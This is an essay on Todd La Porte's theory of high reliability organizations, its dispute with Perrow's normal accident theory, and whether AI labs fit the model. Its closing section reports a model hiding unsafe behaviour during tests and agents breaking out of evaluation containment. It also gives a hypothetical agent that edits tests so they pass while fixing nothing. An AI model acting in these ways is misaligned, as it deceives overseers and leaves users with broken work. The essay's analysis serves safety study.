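# La Porte's "High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk" and whether AI labs can be high reliability organizations

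## The Berkeley studies of organizations that must not fail

A high reliability organization (HRO) is one that society requires not to fail, and that almost never does, even though it runs a hazardous technology at high capacity. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in the mid-1980s from studies of air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and a California electric utility. In 1996 one of them, the political scientist Todd La Porte, argued in the essay "High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk" that the conditions for this kind of performance are rare, demanding and easily lost. His argument applies to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, if their work is enough like the work the Berkeley group studied.

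### The puzzle

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will sooner or later have major accidents, however well people run them. He developed this view, now known as normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand in time. Tight coupling means that a fault in one part spreads quickly to others, with little time to step in and little slack (spare people, time, money and equipment) to absorb a surprise. Where a system has both, two small faults can combine unexpectedly and the damage can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system,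 not because they happen often.

Engineers usually respond to this kind of worry with redundancy, which means adding backups. Perrow thought backups could make things worse, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

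Perrow also saw a problem of control, which *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) presents as a paradox. Tight coupling calls for central control because the steps must run in a fixed order with no room to improvise, but complexity calls for local control because people on the spot have to work out what is happening when faults combine in unusual ways. Perrow held that no organization can be centralized and decentralized at once, so none can run a complex, tightly coupled system safely in the long run.

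In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) pointed to a few American organizations that did complex and dangerous work every day and hardly ever failed at it. They accepted that the idea of normal accidents, which implies that a large aircraft carrier should be prone to disaster, seemed well grounded in theory and experience.

### What counts as an HRO

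Most organizations are failure-tolerant, meaning that the lessons they learn from their errors are worth more than the harm the errors do, so they can improve by trial and error. A shop that tries a bad window display loses a week's sales and changes the display. Rochlin and his co-authors complained that most research on organizations dealt with this kind and was of little help in understanding a ship at sea.

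In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) identified three ways the organizations they studied differed from failure-tolerant ones. Their operations were tightly coupled, so an error in one place could quickly become a failure of the whole. The public feared their failures and pressed them to avoid any. They also had, "until recently", abundant resources to meet the resulting demand for near-perfect operation. La Porte and Consolini called this predicament "trials without errors", meaning that the organization has to learn and improve even though its next error may be its last trial.

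Gene Rochlin later turned the definition into six criteria, which Roberts lists in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Society lets the organization keep operating only if it stays reliable. It must also keep its output high, so it cannot easily make itself safer by doing less. Its members hesitate to learn the main task by trial and error, and because the work is too complex to script, they have to manage it as it unfolds. Outsiders notice and criticize a drop in service almost as fast as a drop in safety.

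These criteria are narrow, and running something dangerous is not enough to meet them. The sociologist Bourrier (2011) points out in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that the Berkeley group never considered NASA an HRO. In Bourrier's reading, an HRO was defined primarily by its dealings with the surrounding society, which imposed the norm of failure-free operation. Later users of the term mostly forgot that half of the definition and kept the list of admirable internal features.

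### The fieldwork

The founding team came from several disciplines. La Porte was a political scientist who had earlier flown attack aircraft for the US Marine Corps, Rochlin had trained as a physicist, Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist, and Paul Schulman worked on public administration. According to Bourrier, La Porte and Perrow had both served on the commission that President Carter convened after Three Mile Island, so both sides of the later dispute began with work on the same accident.

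The group studied the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the electric operations of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and flight operations on two nuclear carriers, the USS *Enterprise* and the USS *Carl Vinson*. Roberts remembers the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as one of the three original sites, but Bourrier says the group added it later. The 1987 article names "utility grid management", which fits Bourrier's version.

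The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, which managers from the other two organizations also attended. After that the researchers mostly watched. Roberts writes that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use early on, because a researcher has to know roughly what is going on before writing the questions. For three years a team of three followed the two carriers, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. They split up to reduce individual bias. One might work the deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned to launch and recover aircraft from the tower. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace of operations allowed.

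The Berkeley researchers chose their cases in advance for their records of avoiding failure, because they wanted to learn how organizations that could be expected to fail had managed not to. They never drew a wider sample to see which other organizations might qualify.

The researchers were surprised to find that almost the whole crew of a carrier turned over every forty months or so, that many officers were new to their jobs, and that nobody had written down how the ship worked as a whole. Textbooks would suggest a stable, experienced crew working from a thorough manual. Long-serving chief petty officers, who moved between similar ships, carried much of the knowledge. Nearly everyone was training someone else while learning the next job. Rochlin and colleagues came to think that the turnover helped because it kept people from relaxing into routine.

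The arresting gear shows the kind of care involved. A landing aircraft hooks one of four cables stretched across the deck, and each cable has its own engine below to absorb the pull. Each engine has a separate team, in its own compartment, that sets it by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming plane. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the tailhook, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. People at two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening for anything that sounds wrong.

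### Three modes of authority

La Porte and Consolini described authority in these organizations as shifting between three modes, depending on the load. In the routine mode, people follow rank and standard procedures, much as in any bureaucracy. In the high-tempo mode, rank matters less, and people defer to whoever has the skill the situation requires. In the emergency mode, they take on roles they have rehearsed for that kind of emergency.

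Air traffic control shows the change most clearly. On a quiet shift, a controller works a sector of airspace by the rules, under a supervisor. When traffic builds to 22 to 25 aircraft for that controller, colleagues start helping to watch it without being asked. The organization chart stays the same, but during the rush a small team of equals does a job that formally belongs to one person. A radar failure would call for the third mode, in which there is no time to negotiate who does what.

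On aircraft carriers, officers from many units planned the next day's flying by arguing at length, in person and by phone. A senior officer settled the matter by direct order only when they reached an impasse, which was rare. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the obligation to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might review the decision afterwards, but they would not punish the sailor for being wrong.

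This was the group's answer to Perrow's paradox. As Haavik puts it in general terms, leaders centralize the premises of decisions, such as goals, rules and training, and can then leave many of the decisions to people lower down. This is a good answer for heavy traffic and for emergencies that people have foreseen. It less clearly covers combinations of faults that nobody has rehearsed, the case Perrow worried about most.

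### The record in numbers

The group reported that air traffic controllers handled aircraft more than 75 million times a year, and that over five years no two aircraft under positive radar control collided in midair. Crews on a carrier's deck moved aircraft about 600 times a day, and two aircraft touched about once in every 7,000 moves. A deployment of six to eight months typically involved 8,000 to 10,000 arrested landings.

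At 600 moves a day, one deck contact per 7,000 moves means one about every 12 days of operations. That is very good for such a crowded space, but contacts are still regular. Whether an organization "almost never fails" therefore depends on which failures one counts, and the group meant those that kill people or destroy aircraft.

For the midair collisions the count is zero, which calls for a different sum. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of going wrong. The chance that none does is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is close to $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So if nothing has gone wrong in $n$ trials, one can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. Five years at 75 million handlings a year make 375 million trials, and the bound is

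$$p < \frac{3}{375{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{125{,}000{,}000}.$$

At 75 million handlings a year, a collision rate of one in 125 million would produce 0.6 collisions a year, or about one every 20 months. Five years without a collision cannot rule out that rate at the 95% level. The handlings are also not really independent, since controllers share equipment, procedures and weather, and one flight accounts for several handlings as it moves between sectors. The count leaves out collisions with aircraft that were not under radar control. The record is still impressive, but it is compatible with a serious accident in the near future, which is roughly what Perrow would have said.

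The same calculation works for the arresting gear. In April 1987 the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing, or about a million engine settings, and its records contained no setting error that had cost an aircraft. The rule of three puts the rate of such errors below three in a million. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts estimated a rate of about one in a million for the whole fleet, because experienced crew recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years. They added that when someone catches and corrects a wrong setting, the crew does not have to report it and nobody documents it. The landing record therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a wrong setting nearly cost an aircraft.

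The Navy became this reliable partly through trial and error, which high reliability organizations can no longer risk. It lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. In the years after 1946, crews had to relearn their work for jets and the angled deck, at sea and without a manual. The 1987 article describes the Navy's written flight procedures as "the book of historical errors", and says the Soviet Navy, then fitting out its own large carrier, could be expected to lose lives while it learned.

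### The dispute over the evidence

One objection to the Berkeley studies is that the group chose its cases for their success. If every organization in a study is reliable, the study cannot show which of their shared habits made them so, because unreliable organizations may have the same habits. Roberts concedes that most HRO research still selects cases this way. A few successes are enough to challenge the claim that such organizations must already have failed, but far too few to support a recipe for others to follow. The group did not offer one, and Rochlin wrote that making things work better was neither why they were there nor the purpose of their work.

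The group studied only a few sites, and only parts of the organizations. Flight operations, for example, are just one part of what a carrier does. Roberts worries that by studying subunits, the team may have found a precise solution to the wrong problem. The grounding of the *Enterprise* on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, supports this concern, because it happened while the ship's arresting gear crews were compiling their remarkable record. The 1987 article suggests that a difficult exercise, which combined the elements of what were usually two exercises, may have contributed.

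Perrow questioned whether the researchers had kept their objectivity after so long among the people they studied. The carrier article gives some grounds for his doubt. It appeared in the Navy's own journal, thanks "our gracious host, the Navy community", and is often admiring. But it also reports that a "can-do" Navy is reluctant to admit it is unready until very late, and that risks rose visibly on one carrier that lost two weeks of training to budget cuts. Bourrier argues in the researchers' defence that close observation shows how people adjust to trouble on an ordinary day, which the documents Perrow used, written after the event, tend to miss. But Bourrier also finds that the group never described its methods very exactly, so it is hard to tell whether Perrow was right to doubt their objectivity.

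In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book on the safety of US nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan formally set the Berkeley view against Perrow's, calling the first optimistic and the second pessimistic. *High reliability organizations*, a 2019 post on the blog Understanding Society, quotes his fair summary of the optimists' belief that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". The nuclear arsenal seemed to support the optimists, since no accident with an American weapon had ever set off a nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a series of close calls in the records and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better. By comparison, the carrier evidence has a gap, because the corrected errors went unrecorded.

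La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that the theories do not compete, and presented his group's research as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow, writing in the same journal that year, did not accept that the Berkeley work grew out of his own. La Porte seems right that the theories are logically compatible, since "sooner or later" and "hardly ever so far" can both be true of one organization. But if the theories do not compete, the organizations' clean records cannot count as evidence against Perrow.

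Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so no accident-free period could refute it. Researchers who use the theory disagree about which accidents fit it. Rochlin and his co-authors counted Bhopal and Chernobyl as accidents that met Perrow's criteria, but Bourrier notes that Perrow refused to count either as a normal accident. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, concludes that normal accident theory fails to explain any real accident. Researchers also disagree about whether the Berkeley cases were ever the kind of system Perrow meant. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it.

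Rochlin anticipated some of this. He thought the group needed a label but regretted its choice, because "high reliability" suggests an absolute, fixed standard. He preferred "reliability-seeking", which describes what an organization's members are trying to do without implying that they will succeed. That term also fits what Bourrier says the researchers found most unusual at their sites, a constant doubt about whether current practices would ever be enough. The original label stuck, and companies and hospitals have since adopted it as a mark of excellence.

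## La Porte's argument that the conditions are rare, costly and easily lost

La Porte's essay appeared in June 1996 in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* (volume 4, number 2, pages 60 to 71), in a special issue on reliable organizations edited by Gene Rochlin. Its title describes HROs as unlikely, demanding and at risk. Ten years later, when NASA was planning to send people to the Moon and Mars, La Porte covered much of the same ground in *Institutional Issues for Continued Space Exploration* (2006), written for a NASA history volume. The following reconstruction of his argument relies mainly on that later text. In it, he credited the 1996 essay and the Berkeley group's other articles as sources for the conditions inside an HRO, so the list is the work of the Berkeley project as a whole.

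### Conditions inside the organization

An HRO is as committed to production as it is to safety, since an aircraft carrier that never launches aircraft isn't doing its job. La Porte describes the balance between the two as shifting with the workload. When work is slow, safety formally comes first, though people find it harder to stay watchful. When work is busy, production becomes a higher priority and people become more alert. The commitment to both rests on agreement, inside the organization and in society, about how serious a failure would be and how much the service is worth. That agreement also helps secure funding for prevention.

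The people who run the system have to be extraordinarily good at it, which takes careful recruitment and continuous training. Specialists in reliability also need enough status to be able to reach the top of the organization. On a carrier, for example, the safety officer is a senior officer who reports directly to the captain. HROs also check maintenance strictly and keep large databases on the system's performance so that they know what condition it is in. NASA is La Porte's prime example of such record-keeping.

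Redundancy takes several forms. Work overlaps, so one unit can take over when another is overloaded or breaks down. Operators rotate through several jobs so they can regroup when something surprises them. Managers also keep incompatible jobs from depending too much on each other. This partly answers Perrow's objection to backups, because it removes some interactions.

When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever is most skilled at the task, as it did among the air traffic controllers. La Porte adds that people carry out these decisions very quickly, with little chance to review or reverse them, so an HRO has to find its mistakes before it acts. Some HROs have several internal groups look for the same potential failures and reward them for competing. The groups report to different levels of management, so senior people hear of a flaw quickly and any one manager has more trouble withholding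 it. La Porte cites his research with Craig Thomas on nuclear power plants for this practice.

HROs also reward people for reporting errors, including their own, because a mistake someone admits at once can still be corrected. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who worked with the Berkeley group, described an example with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld in 1999. A sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to land bases until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck. But even the carriers did not apply the principle everywhere, as the unreported errors in setting the arresting gear show.

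The last internal condition is a culture of reliability, by which La Porte means the norms and informal habits of the people closest to the hazard. He calls culture a "slippery concept" but thinks it is the most important condition, because the others are hard to achieve without it. Operators take a wary pride in their skill, and whoever spots a problem is responsible for it until someone solves it. Operators also insist on wide discretion during their own watch, and often trust their feel for the system over the knowledge of engineers who work further away. Sometimes they "go illegal", breaking a formal procedure because following it would make the work less safe.

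That habit is hard to reconcile with strict procedure. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, asks how to tell good adjustments from bad ones and treats the question as still open. La Porte would presumably answer that competent people under close observation will mostly make good ones, so this condition depends on several of the others.

### Conditions outside the organization

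All this is expensive and tiring, and La Porte doubts that an organization can keep it up without pressure from outsiders, whom he calls "watchers". When watchers are aggressive and well informed, executives and regulators are more likely to accept spending on reliability as legitimate and to absorb the cost. Managers who want to protect a safety budget can point to someone who will hold them to account if they cut it.

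Some watchers are above the operating unit in the same organization, in a utility's corporate headquarters or the higher military command. An industry can also set up its own watchers, as American nuclear operators did with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other watchers have a stake in the service or the hazard, such as regulators, local governments, citizen groups and the pilots who depend on air traffic control. La Porte also counts professional peers and former employees, whom operators tend to respect because they know the work.

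Outside watchers need access to what happens inside the organization. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations two or three inspectors at each nuclear plant, with nearly complete access to its information and review meetings. Military liaison officers work inside air traffic control centers. On a nuclear carrier, the engineering officers have to report reactor problems to a central office in Washington as well as to the captain, so the captain cannot conceal them. Other channels are only occasional, such as the daylong emergency exercise that nuclear utilities have to carry out with local and state officials. Federal inspectors watch the exercise and can impose heavy sanctions if it goes badly.

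The watchers also need credible, current information about how the system is running. La Porte lists annual evaluations, hazard indices, statistical summaries and early signs of danger. Most of this has to come from the organization itself, so the watchers have reason to care whether its staff report errors honestly.

### Why HROs are unlikely

The conditions depend on one another. Letting the most skilled person take charge is safe only if that person really is skilled, and groups that search for errors will find more of them if people admit their own. An organization that adopts half the conditions may therefore get much less than half the benefit.

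La Porte uses NASA as an example of several internal conditions, including performance data and formal reviews that search for possible failures. NASA nevertheless lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, and the fourteen astronauts aboard them. These losses fit the view that the conditions work only together, but they would also fit the view that the list leaves something out.

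Ordinary incentives work against several of the conditions. La Porte says that most public organizations and many private ones control people mainly by punishing them, so a sensible employee hides mistakes. Senior managers may want a search for errors, but their subordinates are seldom enthusiastic because they expect it to end in blame. Moving authority to the most skilled people has a similar problem, because those who outrank them have to step back and help.

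Nobody knows how to create such an organization from scratch. The Berkeley researchers observed their sites for nearly ten years, but the operations were already mature and fairly routine when they arrived. "We do not know exactly how they got there," La Porte wrote. He told NASA that its spaceflights, unlike the operations he had studied, lacked this maturity and routine. Someone who wants to build an HRO therefore has a description of the finished organization but very little information about the order in which to build it or how many accidents to expect along the way.

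### What they demand

Slack is the clearest cost. A controller who is free to help a busy colleague looks underused on a quiet day, and two groups that search for the same flaw look like duplication. Training also takes people away from production. La Porte says only that the necessary patterns of cooperation are unusually intense and costly. He does not estimate these costs, so a manager cannot use his argument to work out how much reliability a given budget would buy.

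The conditions also demand a lot of staff, who have to engage fully with the work and accept strong pressure from their peers, because an employment contract and a rulebook will not produce the attention the work needs. They also have to work under observation, which La Porte says can include random drug tests. Leaders give up some control over what outsiders know, and have to pay for reviews that may embarrass them.

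Because high reliability demands so much of an organization, La Porte also asks why engineers propose technologies that need extraordinary behavior before they deliver their benefits, and what would make them look for designs that do the same job with less dependence on near-perfect operation. These are sensible questions given his argument, since if few organizations can run a technology safely, one remedy is to choose a technology that more of them can run. He admits that this kind of research is itself very demanding, and that many institutional leaders dispute whether such changes are desirable.

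### Why they are at risk

Tight budgets are one source of danger. In *Changing NASA* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the Challenger and Columbia accidents happened partly because NASA never had the resources for its ambitions. NASA had to keep to its launch schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It did halt flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the schedule left no time to study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to survive.

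One of these was the erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, which first appeared on the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow any erosion. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seals could tolerate more of it, and carried on, and each decision became the precedent for the next. A flight with damage might also be followed by one with none, which suggested that the problem was under control. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to treat a known fault as normal. *Challenger* broke up after an O-ring failed. NASA had begun to accept another fault, damage from foam that came off the external fuel tank, even before the first shuttle flew. Its planners expected launches to damage the heat-shielding tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so they treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. A foam strike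 eventually destroyed *Columbia*. The shuttle shows how skilled people can draw the wrong lesson from repeated success, though it is not an example of an HRO in decline, because the Berkeley group never considered NASA an HRO.

The people who control the money also misread success. George Frederickson and La Porte described this paradox in a 2002 article on airport security, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobody can see a hijacking that screening has prevented, so the better the screening works, the less visible evidence there is of its value, and the more it looks like a good place to save money.

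Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a full prevention program holds the chance of a disaster to 1% a year. A budget committee cuts the program, and is undecided, at even odds, between two views: either the cut does no harm, or it raises the chance to 5% a year. Five years then pass without a disaster. The committee's probability that the cut was harmless should now be

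$$\frac{0.99^5}{0.99^5+0.95^5} \approx \frac{0.951}{0.951+0.774} \approx 0.55.$$

After five years with nothing going wrong, it has risen only from 50% to 55%, though the committee may well feel vindicated. La Porte puts a generation of managers at 10 to 15 years. Even if the cut did raise the risk to 5% a year, a manager who made it and stayed for twelve years would have a 54% chance ($0.95^{12}$) of leaving before anything went wrong.

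La Porte notes that outsiders force their way into an agency's daily life especially after a major failure. This suggests that interest in outside watchers, and funding for them, will also decline during a long quiet period.

A crew can also lose its reliability quickly. On February 9, 2001, the nuclear submarine USS *Greeneville* made an emergency ascent off Hawaii as a demonstration for civilian guests. It came up under the *Ehime Maru*, a Japanese fisheries training ship, and nine people on the ship died. The submarine was running behind schedule, and the captain had cut short the periscope search. A sailor tracking nearby vessels had data showing that one was close, but did not report it.

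Budget cuts do not explain this case well, since nobody had cut the crew's training that morning. The crew was short of time, and the sailor's silence is what one would expect where people defer to rank. The crew may also have been less reliable than it seemed, and had not yet met a situation that exposed this. La Porte cites the Navy's long record of safety aboard nuclear submarines as a success, but a good record in one part of the work is weak evidence of reliability in the others.

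### Institutional constancy

Some technologies do harm that nobody will detect for decades. In another 1996 article, on long-lived hazards, La Porte and Ann Keller introduced the idea of institutional constancy, which means keeping the same commitments, and the capacity to meet them, across many generations of managers. Reliability, by contrast, concerns how well an organization runs its system now.

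Constancy matters because people can be held accountable only if a failure appears soon enough. When a plane crashes, the public can find the people responsible and punish them. If a nuclear waste store leaks after sixty years, those people will, as La Porte puts it, have "retired, died, or moved on". He expects the public to ask for assurances of constancy instead. He expects this demand to be strongest where a program is large and its effects may be irreversible, where a failure would be terrible even if improbable, and where later generations bear much of the risk but get little of the benefit.

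An organization has to show that it intends to keep its word and will be able to. La Porte separates the two because an organization may lose the capacity while remaining sincere, or have the capacity and still fail to convince anybody. To show its intent, it needs written commitments that later critics can use against its leaders, and senior people who repeat those commitments in public. It also needs norms, like those of the Marine Corps, that are strong enough to outlast a change of leadership. Outside groups have to be ready to object if the next generation wavers, and La Porte would give them a formal role and ongoing funding.

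To keep the capacity, an organization has to pass on its technical knowledge. La Porte thinks this requires having some of the next generation already working alongside the present one. The organization also needs analysts who study how today's decisions will affect later capabilities, and a visible ability to detect failures early, with resources set aside to repair them. None of this requires keeping the same people, since crews on the aircraft carriers turned over constantly.

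Budgets, elections and profit reports run on much shorter cycles than these commitments. La Porte thought the argument applied almost equally to private firms, which have strong incentives to take gains now and put off costs. He offered little on how to achieve constancy, and wrote that the literature contained almost nothing insightful on how to increase it. His list is better read as an account of what the public would reasonably want to see than as a tested method.

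### How far the list can be trusted

The evidence for the other conditions is better, but still thin. La Porte warns that his findings come mainly from a few cases each of three types of organization, not from a systematic sample. Nobody knows how many HROs there are. He says that the conditions "seem associated with extraordinary performance", not that they cause it. An organization that lacks several of them has good reason to worry, but nobody can calculate from the list how much more likely it is to fail.

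Later users have mostly been less careful. Bourrier writes that the Berkeley list was meant as a starting point for research but became a set of minimal conditions for a successful high-risk organization. One author presented it as a four-step model of quality management. Hospitals have been especially keen on the label, but Bourrier doubts that health care will ever be an HRO. Hospitals that harm patients through preventable errors usually stay open, so society evidently does not impose on them the rule against failure that defines an HRO. If La Porte is right that internal habits decay without outside pressure, an organization that copies only the internal half of his list leaves out the pressure needed to maintain those habits.

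Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* gives the best-known list today, which has five principles: paying attention to small failures, resisting simple explanations, staying close to daily operations, building the capacity to recover, and deferring to expertise. Midwest Reliability Organization's *The Five Principles of High Reliability Organizations* (2022) is about this list. All five principles describe how people inside an organization should think and act, whereas La Porte's conditions also require outsiders with the power and information to hold those people to that standard.

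## Whether AI development is the kind of work these organizations do

The Berkeley researchers watched people run machines that others had designed and that had been in service for years. AI labs also run systems, but much of their work is making new ones. La Porte's conditions therefore may not suit an AI lab, regardless of how well it meets them.

### The stable-technology objection

The argument against the comparison is that HROs understand their technology almost completely and it changes slowly, while AI labs cannot fully predict what their models will do and replace them within months. By this argument, drills, procedures and expert judgment can do little for a lab, because they make an organization reliable only if its technology stays the same long enough for people to learn it.

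La Porte and Consolini, of the Berkeley group, wrote in 1991 that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote this and argue that such knowledge makes the sites the Berkeley group studied special cases. They count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of carrier flying, such as jets, the angled deck and the steam catapult. They also note that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years because nobody had managed to introduce new technology safely. Where knowledge is this complete, they add, standard engineering methods can reduce the risk fairly easily.

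That last claim goes too far. The arresting gear crews knew what setting each aircraft needed, but they still had to set the gear correctly about a million times. The same 1991 passage attributes stable technology to a "drive for technical predictability", so stability is partly an organization's choice. A lab could make its technology more stable by releasing fewer models and studying each one for longer, but it would give up some of the output that an HRO is supposed to keep high.

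The second step is harder. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or just normal. Inspecting an O-ring also doesn't change how well it seals, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that an advanced model may hide unsafe behavior during a test.

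The research that labs would rely on is also immature. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behavior of very capable systems compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. The sample is small, and only one person coded it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, deny that any of this makes AI exceptional, because older hardware and software surprised engineers too. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules began to read the same sensors differently. The point about surprise is fair, but it does little for the comparison with HROs, because Dulac and colleagues put the shuttle at the opposite extreme from the Berkeley sites. At any time, the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers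 (permissions to fly with an unresolved problem) on a list of just over 4,000 critical components. A lab that trains a new kind of model is more like the shuttle program than like a carrier.

Kroll and colleagues offer a good counterexample to the third step. Large internet companies keep their services running while constantly changing the software, using a discipline called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the error budget. Suppose a company wants its service to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up the 43 minutes, the engineers can hold back new features until the service is stable. Leaders agree to the limit beforehand, so the engineers don't have to argue for it again at every launch.

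So procedures can work on a technology that keeps changing. But the method allows some failure by design, and it depends on the company wanting the service to stay up. Kroll and colleagues note that leaders often keep the power to override it. These companies are failure-tolerant organizations because an outage is usually survivable and teaches the engineers something, but no one could set a sensible monthly allowance for catastrophes.

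An AI lab is also failure-tolerant for most of its errors. If a chatbot gives a bad recipe, the lab can correct the next version. But it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a release that lets many people do serious harm, so it has to learn to prevent these failures without experiencing them first.

A lab could apply HRO discipline to the parts of this work it understands. The procedures for accessing the weights, approving a release and monitoring users can stay much the same from one model to the next, so staff can rehearse them, check each other and report mistakes. This is the best reply to the objection, and it means a good part of the comparison still holds.

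AI development still only partly resembles the work of high reliability organizations. People can follow a release procedure perfectly while its tests miss the dangerous behavior. Security also depends on what the model can do, so a lab that doesn't know its model's capabilities doesn't know how well its security will hold. Barkett and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation broke out of their containment.

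Discipline also depends on some agreement about the danger. A carrier crew works beside the jets and can see what a mistake would do. People at an AI lab are seldom the ones their mistakes would hurt, and those who write about AI risk disagree about what the hazard is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which cites La Porte's 1996 essay, starts from the possibility of human extinction. Kroll and colleagues reject that framing, saying it distracts from how harm arises in particular systems already in use.

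### Developers, operators and deployers

The Berkeley group mostly studied operators, who inherit whatever mistakes the designers made. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737 MAX, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. On two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it before the planes crashed. Better habits at the airlines could not have removed this design flaw.

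An AI lab does the designer's job when it trains a model and part of the operator's job when it runs the model on its servers. The hospitals, police forces and companies that use the model do the rest of the operator's job. The earliest of these works on AI and HROs, Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), was mainly about these users. Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as an HRO, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve this.

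His example is face recognition. In 15 deployments, the South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. Officers with time to check every alarm might still use such a system safely. An officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check, so the organization has no chance to catch the system's errors even if the technology is the same.

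This rule is sensible but very restrictive. If HROs are as rare as La Porte thought, few organizations could use AI for dangerous work. The rule could also give developers an excuse. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often push responsibility down to whoever is meant to supervise the machine. After an Uber test car failed to recognize a cyclist in 2018 and killed her, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who only watch automation tend to lose track of what it is doing, so they are often poor backups.

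A developer can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Kroll and colleagues mention a badly formatted update to a popular security program, which crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. Backups don't help if they share the fault. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because its mechanics had left the O-rings off three new oil plugs. Similarly, if a hospital checks a model's answers with a second copy of the same model, both copies may make the same mistakes. Dietterich recommends combining diverse models, which helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

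Later papers applied the idea more directly to AI systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) included high reliability theory in a guide to AI accidents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) drew on HRO principles for the design of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Dietterich had already proposed that AI systems should monitor the human team for overconfidence and halt operations when they detect it. But someone would then have to make sure that the monitoring system is trustworthy, and a good score in training isn't enough to show that.

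### Reliable and unsafe

Leveson and colleagues object to the word "reliability". In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant that never misses a day's production but poisons people living nearby is reliable but unsafe.

An accident can also happen when every component is reliable. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals, as engineers had expected. The software registered them as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, engines and software had all met their specifications.

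The same thing can happen with an AI agent. Suppose a lab trains an agent to repair software and scores it by whether a set of automatic tests passes. The agent learns to edit the tests so that they pass. Over 1,000 tasks, it gets a perfect score and repairs nothing. A second agent completes 900 repairs and reports that it could not manage the other 100. By this score, the first agent is 100% reliable and the second is 90% reliable, but anyone who depends on the software would be much safer with the second.

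Redundancy would not catch the first agent, because a second checker who only looks at whether the tests pass will also approve its work. Leveson and colleagues argue that backups in general protect against random component failures but not against design errors. A lab could have attentive staff, overlapping checks and strict procedures and still approve the cheating agent if everyone is checking the wrong thing.

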